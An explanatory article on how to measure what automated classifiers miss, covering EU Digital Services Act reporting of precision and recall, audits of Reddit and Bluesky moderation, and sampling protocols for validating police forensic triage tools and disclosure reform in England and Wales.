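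Prevalence weighted by views doesn't fit either formula. If 0.05% of 100 million views went to violating posts, those 50,000 views could belong to 1,000 posts with 50 views each or to one post with 50,000. Calculating recall by views would also require knowing how many views the removed posts would have received if they had stayed up, which nobody can observe.

### What the EU requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. Others report once a year, though most small companies are exempt.

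*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the template for these reports. Platforms have had to collect data for it since 1 July 2025. The largest had to publish their first reports in this format, covering July to December 2025, by the end of February 2026. Other platforms' first full-year reports in this format cover 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027.

The template has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which platforms must fill in for each moderation system. Some rows cover posts the platform moderated on its own initiative, and others cover posts that users or officially recognised "trusted flaggers" reported. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. A recall figure for reported posts leaves out every violating post that nobody reported, so readers need to check which row a number comes from.

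Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures, in up to 5,000 characters. They may add other measures, such as the elusion rate. Elsewhere in the template, they must report a measure of people's exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. This is close to prevalence, which few companies used to publish.

Another part of the template gives a minimum number of misses. The European Commission (2024) requires platforms to count the complaints about their refusals to act on a notice, and the refusals they then reversed. Each genuine reversal is a miss the platform has admitted, so these counts can set an upper limit on recall. But the notices concern content that users consider illegal, so the counts may leave out ordinary reports of posts that only break the platform's own rules.

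### Why removed content alone cannot yield recall

The template's instructions describe the three measures as "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". An auditor can measure precision by drawing a random sample of removed posts and counting how many broke the rules. Removed posts alone aren't enough to measure recall, because a miss is a post that the system didn't remove.

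In the million-item collection, the removed posts consist of 4,000 real cases, 2,000 false alarms and no misses. Recall calculated from these posts alone is 4,000 ÷ 4,000, or 100%. A classifier that removed one violating post and missed the other 4,999 would also score 100%.

The phrase presumably means the recall of the systems that remove content automatically. Measuring recall requires a wider set of posts, and under the template, the platform chooses that set. The choice can greatly change the result, as the table shows for one classifier. The last two rows use the earlier examples, in which complaints revealed 100 misses and 3,500 of the 5,000 cases were openly worded.

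| Violating posts included in the calculation | Caught by the classifier | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000, estimated from a random sample of visible posts | 4,000 | 80% |
| Only those the classifier removed | 4,000 of 4,000 | 100% |
| Those the platform eventually removed, including after complaints | 4,000 of 4,100 | 98% |
| A test set of openly worded posts | 3,400 of 3,500 | 97% |

A platform could publish any of these figures without making an arithmetic error. Readers would need the description of the method to see that three of them leave out most of the misses.

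"Accuracy" is just as loosely defined. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could base it on a fresh review of sampled decisions, on the share of decisions that nobody overturned, or on only a description in words. They cite a study of Instagram's reports and related data that discusses non-equivalent measures with labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". An accuracy figure based on complaints is the easiest to produce but the least informative, because a platform can improve it by upholding fewer complaints. Readers also can't use complaints to check the figure, since it was calculated from them.

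The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare target levels of precision and recall before each period, so that outsiders can tell when they fall short. They acknowledge that platforms would have a reason to set easy targets, and suggest requiring platforms to publish the targets they use internally.

### The case for precision and recall, and the cost

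A draft of the Commission's template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". Before the Commission settled on the final version, Wei and colleagues argued that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, because each relates to a different right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Low precision means that many of the posts a platform removes are legitimate, which interferes with freedom of expression, while low recall means that it leaves up much of the illegal hate speech, which fails to protect people from discrimination. A single accuracy figure would not show which of these problems a platform had.

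Another argument against relying on accuracy draws on the EU's AI Act, which also uses the term. Expert guidelines that influenced the Act contain a footnote explaining that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application. This is weak support because the guidelines concern another law. The statistical argument is stronger because the ten-word filter that missed two thirds of toxic comments was still nearly 95% accurate.

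The main objection to the reporting duty is cost, and the duty has to be proportionate because the Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business. Wei and colleagues answer that stratified sampling makes measuring recall affordable. At their labeller's speed of 600 comments an hour, estimating personal attacks to within 20% would take about two to eight hours for each of the six Reddit communities.

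That answer holds for common violations in a few communities, but less well for rare ones across the EU. If one visible post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample needs about 96,000 labels for the same precision. Repeating this in all 24 official languages would take 2.3 million labels every six months, or about 3,800 hours of work at 600 labels an hour and 38,000 hours at 60 an hour. Score-based sampling would reduce this work. So would labelling with a language model, as Pinterest does, if the platform corrected for the model's mistakes. A platform could also accept wider margins for smaller languages and publish them, since a rough estimate of recall is more useful than an exact figure for the wrong set of posts.

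### Six Reddit communities

Wei and colleagues used their Reddit labels to estimate how many personal attacks moderation had caught. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each community, using threads from an archive for December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments per community to estimate the share that were attacks, and compared this with the share of comments that had disappeared.

| Community | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Recall, at most |
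|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.77% | 7.00% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 0.70% | 4.75% | 13% |
| r/wow | 0.75% | 4.25% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 0.89% | 4.00% | 18% |
| r/sex | 2.06% | 3.00% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 7.65% | 1.50% | 84% |

For r/politics, the calculation is 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 7.00), or 9.9%. Its moderators removed about the same share of comments as the moderators of r/AskReddit and r/wow but left far more attacks visible, a difference that the removal figures alone do not show.

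These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments, so they counted every one as a personal attack. This matters most in r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removed comments were attacks, recall would be 34% instead of 84% in r/legaladvice, and about 1% in r/politics. The low limit for r/politics is therefore strong evidence that most attacks there stayed up, but the high limit for r/legaladvice doesn't show that its moderators caught most of them.

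The paper's margins of error appear too narrow. It gives a 95% interval of 9.2% to 10.7% for r/politics, which implies that 400 labels measured the rate of visible attacks to within about 8% of its value. But the researchers themselves calculate that getting within 20% would take 1,033 labels. The rates in the table correspond to 28 attacks among 400 comments in r/politics and six among 400 in r/legaladvice. Exact intervals for simple random samples of that size would put the limit on recall between 7% and 14% in r/politics, and between 70% and 93% in r/legaladvice. The researchers' stratified sampling would narrow these ranges only slightly. Moderation in r/politics still looks poor, but the result for r/legaladvice is much less certain than the paper suggests.

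The archive doesn't record whether a person or software removed each comment, so the figures also combine the two. Article 15(1)(e) covers only the software. The combined figure arguably matters more to users, who see whatever both have missed.

### Two audits of Bluesky

Bluesky, which has about 40 million users, publishes every label its moderation service applies, so outsiders can check the service without the company's help. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* examined 1,000 random posts from 2025. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policies, and a third decided when they disagreed. They considered 27 posts harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six, so the service's estimated recall is 22%.

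The estimate is rough because the sample contains only 27 harmful posts. The exact method used earlier for elusion rates gives a 95% interval of 8.6% to 42.3%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 6, 22) gives the lower limit and BETA.INV(0.975, 7, 21) gives the upper. The true recall could be nearly twice the estimate or less than half of it, but the sample is good evidence that Bluesky labelled fewer than half of the harmful posts.

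Software labels most sexual and graphic images within seconds, and it had caught six of the ten harmful posts of the kinds it handles (interval 26% to 88%). Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17 (0% to 20%), which were of kinds that depend more on human moderators, such as rudeness, threats and intolerance. According to the researchers, this is because moderators usually see only posts that someone reports or the system flags. Half of the "rude" labels arrived more than eight days after the post.

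The study also reports a precision of 84%, measured on a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts. That sample had about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky applied the "porn" label 7.4 million times and the "threat" label fewer than 12,000 times. The researchers agreed with every "porn" label they checked but only half of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95%.

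*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 2.7% of 1,000 random posts were harmful and 0.6% were labelled. The two studies share several authors and apparently the same sample, so they don't confirm each other. Majumdar and colleagues also collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels between March and December 2025.

This makes a better estimate possible. A count of all the labels has no sampling error, so the random sample is needed only for the posts that Bluesky didn't label. Of those, 21 in 994 were harmful, which implies about 24 million misses among 1.13 billion unlabelled posts. If 95% of the 11.9 million labels were correct, Bluesky caught about 11.3 million harmful posts:

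recall = 11.3 million ÷ (11.3 million + 23.8 million) ≈ 32%

The interval is now about 24% to 43%, roughly half as wide as before, with no extra reading. The 32% is probably a little high, because some posts carry several labels and the total may include labels on whole accounts. A regulator could do the same with any platform that disclosed its removals and allowed random sampling of what remained.

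Both estimates depend on what the researchers considered harmful. The researchers agreed with each other on 91% of the posts in the two samples, but they saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have been able to read. Bluesky also applied 2.4 million labels to accounts in 2025. If some of the 21 unlabelled posts came from labelled accounts, Bluesky had acted against those accounts without labelling the posts.

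Two other figures from Majumdar and colleagues are easy to misread. They judged 34.6% of another 1,000 unlabelled posts harmful, but they had picked posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labelled. Among random unlabelled posts, the rate was 2.1%. They also report that the best AI model scored 0.60 on a measure combining precision and recall, nearly three times Bluesky's 0.22. That comparison uses a recall of 12% for Bluesky, but their other figures imply six in 27, or 22%. With that recall, Bluesky's score would be 0.36, and the model's would be less than twice as high.

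Bluesky's own report for 2025 gives the share of labels that people applied by hand, such as 18% for nudity and 8% for self-harm. The audit's measurements of labelling speed broadly support those figures. The figures describe how Bluesky divides the work between people and software, but a reader couldn't use them to estimate how many harmful posts Bluesky missed.

### Questions to ask of a published figure

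- Which violating posts does the calculation include? If it covers only posts that the platform removed or users reported, it leaves out most misses.
- How did the platform look for misses? A random sample of visible posts can reveal cases that nobody reported.
- Do the removals and the estimate of misses cover the same rule, language and period?
- Does the figure count posts or views?
- Who decided what was a violation, and did they know what the classifier had decided?
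- How many real cases is the figure based on, and what is the margin of error?
- Has the platform changed its policy, threshold or method since the last report?
- Did it set a target before the period began?

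## Checking police and forensic triage tools

A platform can judge its moderation by an average over millions of posts, but police need to know both how often a classifier misses evidence across many investigations and whether it missed any on a particular suspect's phone. Random sampling can measure the overall miss rate with a reasonable amount of reviewing. It usually can't show that nothing was missed on a single phone, because a case may depend on a handful of items, which a sample can easily leave out.

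### Sampling a single device

Suppose a classifier has gone through a seized computer and left 200,000 images unflagged, and five of them are relevant to the investigation. An investigator looks at a random 2,000, or 1%. Each relevant image has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

To raise the chance of seeing at least one of the five to 95%, the investigator has to look at 45% of the images, or about 90,000, since 1 − (1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.95. A 95% chance of seeing all five would require looking at about 198,000.

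| Relevant images among the 200,000 | Chance that a sample of 2,000 includes any | Images to view for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 190,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 90,000 |
| 20 | 18% | 28,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 5,900 |
| 500 | 99% | 1,200 |

A small sample can show that a tool has failed badly on a device, but a sample with no missed images is only weak evidence that the tool didn't miss a few elsewhere on it. If the tool missed five images on one computer in ten and none on the others, finding no missed images in a sample of 2,000 from one computer lowers the chance that the tool missed five images on that computer from 10% to 9.6%.

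The same samples are much more useful when pooled, because together they give a fair measurement of the tool. Suppose a laboratory takes 2,000 unflagged images from each of 100 computers, and every computer contains five misses. The 100 samples will include about five misses in total, which implies an average of five per computer, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. But about 95 of the samples will contain no misses, and an investigator who took this as proof that the tool had missed nothing on those computers would be wrong about all 95.

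Misses may also be less evenly spread. If one computer contained 500 missed images and the other 99 contained none, the samples would again include about five, all from that computer. The laboratory should therefore report how many computers had misses as well as how many images the tool missed.

### What a miss costs

Finding one illegal image may be enough for a possession charge. If a computer holds five such images, and a tool recognises 80% of them and makes unrelated mistakes, the chance that it misses all five is 0.03%. But a victim who appears in only one of the images has a 20% chance of going unnoticed, and the police can't search for a child they don't know about. Mistakes are also often related. If the owner kept all five images in an encrypted folder, the tool could miss every one.

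A threat to life may be a single message. Flagging thousands of messages about cash machines would not make up for missing one about shooting a rival, and an audit that found it six months later would come too late.

A miss can also hurt the suspect. In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to give the defence any material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the defence. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains that investigators must also follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect. A classifier built to flag talk of drugs, cash machines or weapons will not find much of this material. If a suspect wrote "missed the last bus, staying at Mum's" on the night of a theft, a classifier working as intended would still leave the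 message unflagged. Its recall for incriminating messages does not measure how many alibis it misses.

Failures to disclose evidence have contributed to serious injustices. The London School of Economics gives two examples from an official review, neither of which resulted from a classifier's mistake. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in custody before the courts cleared him of rape, and in the Post Office scandal, courts convicted branch managers based on faulty accounting software.

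The harm from a miss also depends on what happens to a device the tool clears. If the tool only decides which devices examiners look at first, a miss causes a delay. That delay can be long, since the Home Office says that around 20,000 devices may be waiting for analysis at any time. If nobody examines the devices the tool clears, the evidence may never be found.

### Early tests of forensic triage

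*Measuring Accuracy of Automated Parsing and Categorization Tools and Processes* (James, Lopez-Fernandez and Gladyhsev, 2015) compared a triage tool with a full examination of the same five storage devices.

| Device | Relevant items in full examination | Found by the tool | Recall | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
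| 4 | 30 | 16 | 53% | 200 |
| 5 | 34 | 4 | 12% | 22 |

The tool's average recall per device was 40%. Across all devices, it found 224 of the 277 relevant items, or 81%, because 200 of them were on device 3, where everything relevant was already in a database of known illegal files. A supplier could truthfully quote the 81%, but a detective with a new device would learn more from the per-device results. On device 2, the tool missed the only relevant item, which supported the suspect's side, and wrongly flagged five others.

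In another test, five examiners used a different tool on five devices from investigations into child abuse images. The examiners' average miss rates ranged from 2% to 26% of the illegal files. All five still sent both devices with illegal files for full examination, because the files they found were enough to raise suspicion. Four also sent on two of the three devices without illegal files. It is encouraging that no examiner wrongly cleared a device, but two devices with illegal files are far too few to show that such mistakes are rare.

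James and colleagues also describe how a forensic unit built such checks into its work. At first, examiners who did not know the triage results fully examined every device in the trial. Once managers were satisfied, they kept the double examination for a sample of about one in ten cases.

These tests are more than ten years old, so they can't supply a miss rate for current tools. Results for abuse-image classifiers also go out of date quickly. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained a model on about a million file names and folder locations from 55,312 storage systems. It recognised 94% of the abuse-related files on systems not used in training. Matching files against a database finds only images already identified, so a classifier like this could lead police to new victims. But even with 94% recall across all files, it could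 miss every illegal file on some computers, for example where the owner gave the files ordinary holiday names.

More recent announcements often emphasise speed. The Forensic Capability Network (2025), a British police forensics body, worked with the University of Warwick on models that find threatening and abusive messages. In one test on invented data, a model found three aggressive phrases among 456 messages in just over a minute, about 21 times faster than an average investigator. The announcement gives no miss rate. Even if the model found all the aggressive phrases in the test, its true recall could be as low as 37%, because there were only three. The network says the models are some way from operational use.

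### Language models and police incident logs

A larger study by Relins and Birks (2026), *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, is an example of a careful check. They examined 2,977 incident logs covering three months in one area of a UK police force to find out how many incidents involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness.

The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers used a small language model on a secure university computer. They split long logs into segments, 3,850 in all, and had the model assess each one five times for each indicator. They sorted the results into "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence". The repeats mattered because the model sometimes found no evidence on one run and strong evidence on the next.

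The researchers used the model's labels to choose 250 segments: 40 in which the model had consistently found nothing, about 25 with strong evidence for each indicator, and the rest uncertain. One person checked every segment for all four indicators.

The review showed that the model flagged too much. It treated hotel stays as homelessness, hospital visits as mental ill health and drinking as drug misuse. To correct the totals, the researchers ran a simulation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 250 reviewed segments at random, allowing repeats, and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each kind of label. They then applied those rates to all 3,850 segments and combined the segments back into logs.

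| Indicator | Logs with any evidence, according to the model | After correction (95% interval) | "No evidence" labels the reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) | 126 of 131 |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) | 165 of 166 |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) | 169 of 170 |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) | 171 of 171 |

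Relins and Birks conclude that the model is good at ruling logs out. The last column supports this, but less strongly than it seems to. For mental ill health, the reviewer found evidence in five of the 131 segments that the model had ruled out. If the same share of the 2,101 ruled-out logs were misses, the model missed about 80 logs, or roughly one in eight of all logs with evidence of mental ill health.

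That estimate is uncertain because of how the researchers chose the segments. At least 91 of the 131 were sampled because the model had flagged them for something else, such as alcohol. Mental ill health may be more common in those incidents than in ordinary ones, so the true miss rate could be lower. As the paper describes it, the correction applies one rate to both groups instead of weighting them by size.

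For homelessness, the reviewer found no misses in 171 passed segments. A simulation that resamples those segments can never produce a miss, so the interval of 2.1–4.0% doesn't allow for any. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of passed segments could be misses. That rate would mean about 47 missed logs, compared with the researchers' estimate of 87 logs in total.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that having only one reviewer is another limitation. They argue that any competent person would catch errors such as the hotel stays, and that a second reviewer would be unlikely to change the overall pattern. This is convincing for the obvious false alarms but less so for misses, because the reviewer judged each segment against the model's label and may have accepted "no evidence" too readily.

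The police force's records could not replace the review. Control-room staff had tagged 358 logs for mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of them. It also found strong evidence in 220 untagged logs. In the examples the researchers read, many tagged logs described prank calls or road incidents, while untagged ones named specific mental health conditions. Staff may have known things that weren't in the logs, but a laboratory that treated these tags as correct answers would get a misleading miss rate.

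Relins and Birks warn against using the labels to prioritise individual cases. Their correction can estimate that about 5% of logs involve substance misuse, but it can't identify which of the 380 logs the model flagged are among them, so someone has to read those logs.

### Sampling police records by score

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights abuses, faced a similar problem with about 2.8 million pages of California police misconduct files. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search for the letters that tell officers they are under investigation. These letters give the investigation's start date and the original allegations, but agencies often scan them into the middle of long files.

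To choose pages for labelling, the team first counted how many telling patterns, such as "internal affairs" or a memo header, appeared on each page. It then divided the pages into high, medium and low tiers and sampled all three, taking more from the high tier. It also limited the number of pages from each county so that the classifier would not simply learn one agency's template.

Language models labelled most of the training pages. People reviewed another 462 pages, which the team kept for testing. At the standard threshold, the classifier found 92.7% of the letters in the test set, with a precision of 72.7%. The published rates imply that it found 101 of 109 letters.

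The team then scored the whole collection. About 91.4% of the pages, or 2.6 million, scored below 0.1. None of the letters in the test set scored that low, and Andrews suggests that a system could reject these pages automatically.

But the test set can't support that step for the whole collection. It contained 353 pages that were not letters. Even if all 353 had scored below 0.1 and had been a random sample of such pages, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 22,000 letters among the 2.6 million, while only about 1,600 pages in the collection scored above 0.9. Andrews warns that the results describe the pages the team labelled, not the full collection.

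Reviewing a random sample of 3,000 low-scoring pages would be a much better test. If none were letters, at most about 2,600 letters could remain among the 2.6 million pages. The tiers could serve the same purpose if the team knew each page's chance of selection, but the county limits make those chances harder to work out. Reviewers would also have to label the pages blind, but the team's review tool showed them the first language model's label and reasoning beside each page.

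### When nobody has checked the "clean" devices

Testing a triage tool requires devices that really contain nothing relevant, as well as devices that do. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers assume, without checking, that the first kind are clean. The study used copies of the working memory of Windows computers, which can reveal malicious software that never reaches the disk. In its collection, a copy counted as clean because of the folder it came from.

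The researchers applied simple rules that examiners might use to spot an infection. The rules flagged every supposedly clean copy, 15 out of 15 in one comparison and 18 out of 18 in another. Some warning signs were more common in the clean copies than in the infected ones.

This doesn't prove that the clean computers were infected, because security software can behave in ways that resemble an attack, and copying the memory of a running computer can create inconsistencies. Nobody had independently checked the computers, so the researchers could not tell a false alarm from an infection.

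Their full system combined the rules with trained models and referred uncertain cases to an analyst. It referred 97.7% of the copies, and still referred 95.3% when the researchers switched off every uncertainty check. A tool that refers so many files might miss very little, but it would save an examiner almost no work.

Two other public collections had related problems. In one, every clean record contained a sign of injected code. A single feature of the host computers also separated clean records from infected ones almost perfectly, so a detector could score well by recognising the computers instead of the malware. In the other collection, the sign of injected code appeared in 53% of the clean records.

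Unverified labels can also hide misses. Suppose a test uses 50 infected computers and 50 that the researchers believe are clean, but five of the second group are infected too. If a tool flags 45 of the known infections and nothing else, the test counts the five unknown infections as correct results. The tool appears to have a recall of 90%, but its true recall is 82% (45 out of 55). Police would make the same mistake if they assumed that every old case in which nobody found evidence contained none.

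NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a draft by a subcommittee advising the US government, recommends judging a tool against facts established independently of its inputs and results. Its example is a scanner that looks for weapons in bags. Testers can plant weapons in some bags, but in the field they depend on later searches to learn what a bag contains, and police may have no legal grounds to search a bag that the scanner passed. The draft also recommends publishing the results even if the police decide not to adopt the tool.

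### Disclosure reform in England and Wales

Investigators in England and Wales will probably rely more on triage tools. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* reports an average of more than four million documents per fraud case. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 36 years of full-time work.

The government asked the barrister Jonathan Fisher to review the disclosure rules, and he published his findings in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* in March 2025. The Home Office replied in July 2026. It accepted 35 of his 45 recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026).

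In the most important change for missed evidence, the Home Office agreed to amend the official code of practice to make clear that investigators and prosecutors can use technology to identify material and don't have to read every item themselves. It also insists that the technology does not replace their legal duties or professional judgement. A new forum that includes police, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers would agree on how to measure accuracy. Keir Starmer's government made these plans, and it is now up to its successor to carry them out.

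Moving away from full reading is reasonable in principle, because nobody can read four million documents and a device yields no evidence while it waits in a queue. The effect on missed evidence will depend on the checks that replace full reading. Eddison-Cook (2026), a lawyer at Peters & Peters, asks in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* what a defence team could request, and from whom, if it suspected that the prosecution's AI had missed something. The government's reply leaves much of this unanswered.

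Fisher recommended that an officer certify, in each case, that investigators had configured the technology correctly and operated it competently. Police and prosecutors objected, and the Home Office preferred assurance by the organisation as a whole. That assurance can establish how well a tool usually works, but not whether an officer selected the right languages or included every folder on a particular phone, which the certificate would have covered.

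A national body could test tools on more cases than any single force has. The Home Office plans to spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation in policing, including a centre called Police.AI that will identify, test and spread tools. The New Statesman reports that each force now largely decides for itself what to buy and how to test it. It also reports that the centre's structure and leadership remain unclear, and that the researcher Daragh Murray regards its promised safeguards as self-regulation without a clear legal framework.

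### A protocol for an investigation

Validation has to begin before the investigation does. A laboratory or national centre can randomly select devices the tool has passed and have someone who doesn't know the tool's result examine each one fully. If examiners find no missed evidence in 60 devices, probably fewer than 5% of passed devices contain any. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 devices, again with no missed evidence. The examiner should separately record evidence that helps the suspect, and the laboratory should report results by language, file type and offence. The laboratory can then keep checking perhaps one case in ten, since phones and tools change.

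Within an investigation, a reviewer can read a random sample of 300 unflagged items in about five hours, at a minute each. The sample has a 95% chance of including at least one item of any kind that makes up 1% of the unflagged material. It can therefore expose a common fault, such as a tool that can't read photographs of handwritten notes, but it can't show that the device holds nothing relevant. The same reviewer should also look for anything that might help the defence.

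Most of the remaining time should go to targeted searches. Investigators can open the folders around each flagged image, read whole conversations on the dates that matter and examine files in formats or languages the tool handles badly. Suppose the five missed images are in the same folder of 300 as an image the tool flagged. An investigator who looks through the folder will see all five, while a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. Targeted searches can still miss an image unconnected to anything the police already know.

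Investigators should also keep a record of what nobody read. For the computer with 200,000 unflagged images, it might look like this:

| Images | Number | What investigators did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 6,000 | Viewed all |
| Unflagged, in the random sample | 300 | Viewed all |
| Unflagged, from targeted searches | 9,500 | Viewed all |
| Unflagged, in damaged or encrypted files | 1,200 | Could not open |
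| Unflagged, all others | 189,000 | Did not view |

The record should also give the tool's version, its threshold, the exact searches and the results of earlier validation. If investigators then reported that they "found no further relevant images", a reader could see that nobody had viewed 190,200 of the images. If the tool later proved faulty, the police would also know which cases to reopen. The Serious Fraud Office had to work that out years afterwards.

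The defence needs this record because the suspect may know where to look. Access to everything would expose the private messages of victims and other people, and Peters & Peters' *Disclosure in the digital age* (2025) reports that Fisher rejected handing over these "keys to the warehouse". In a separate review of the criminal courts, the retired judge Brian Leveson recommended a narrower option, in which the defence could propose search terms for the unused material and a judge would decide any dispute. Eddison-Cook notes that the government has accepted this only in principle and has not yet decided how it would work with AI tools.

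Search terms will not always be enough, because the defence may not know which words a message used. The defence should also be able to request items by date, contact or file type, and see how many items each request returns. Eddison-Cook suggests that if the dispute is about the tool itself, both sides could appoint one independent expert to explain to the court how investigators used it. He doubts that this would work in the largest cases, and the cost would be hard to justify in small ones.

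Many requests would not need an expert. For example, a suspect who says he was at his mother's house on the night of a theft could ask the police to read everything he sent her that evening. If there were 40 messages, an investigator could read them all in under an hour. By contrast, a random sample of 300 from 200,000 unflagged messages would have about a 6% chance of including any of those 40.
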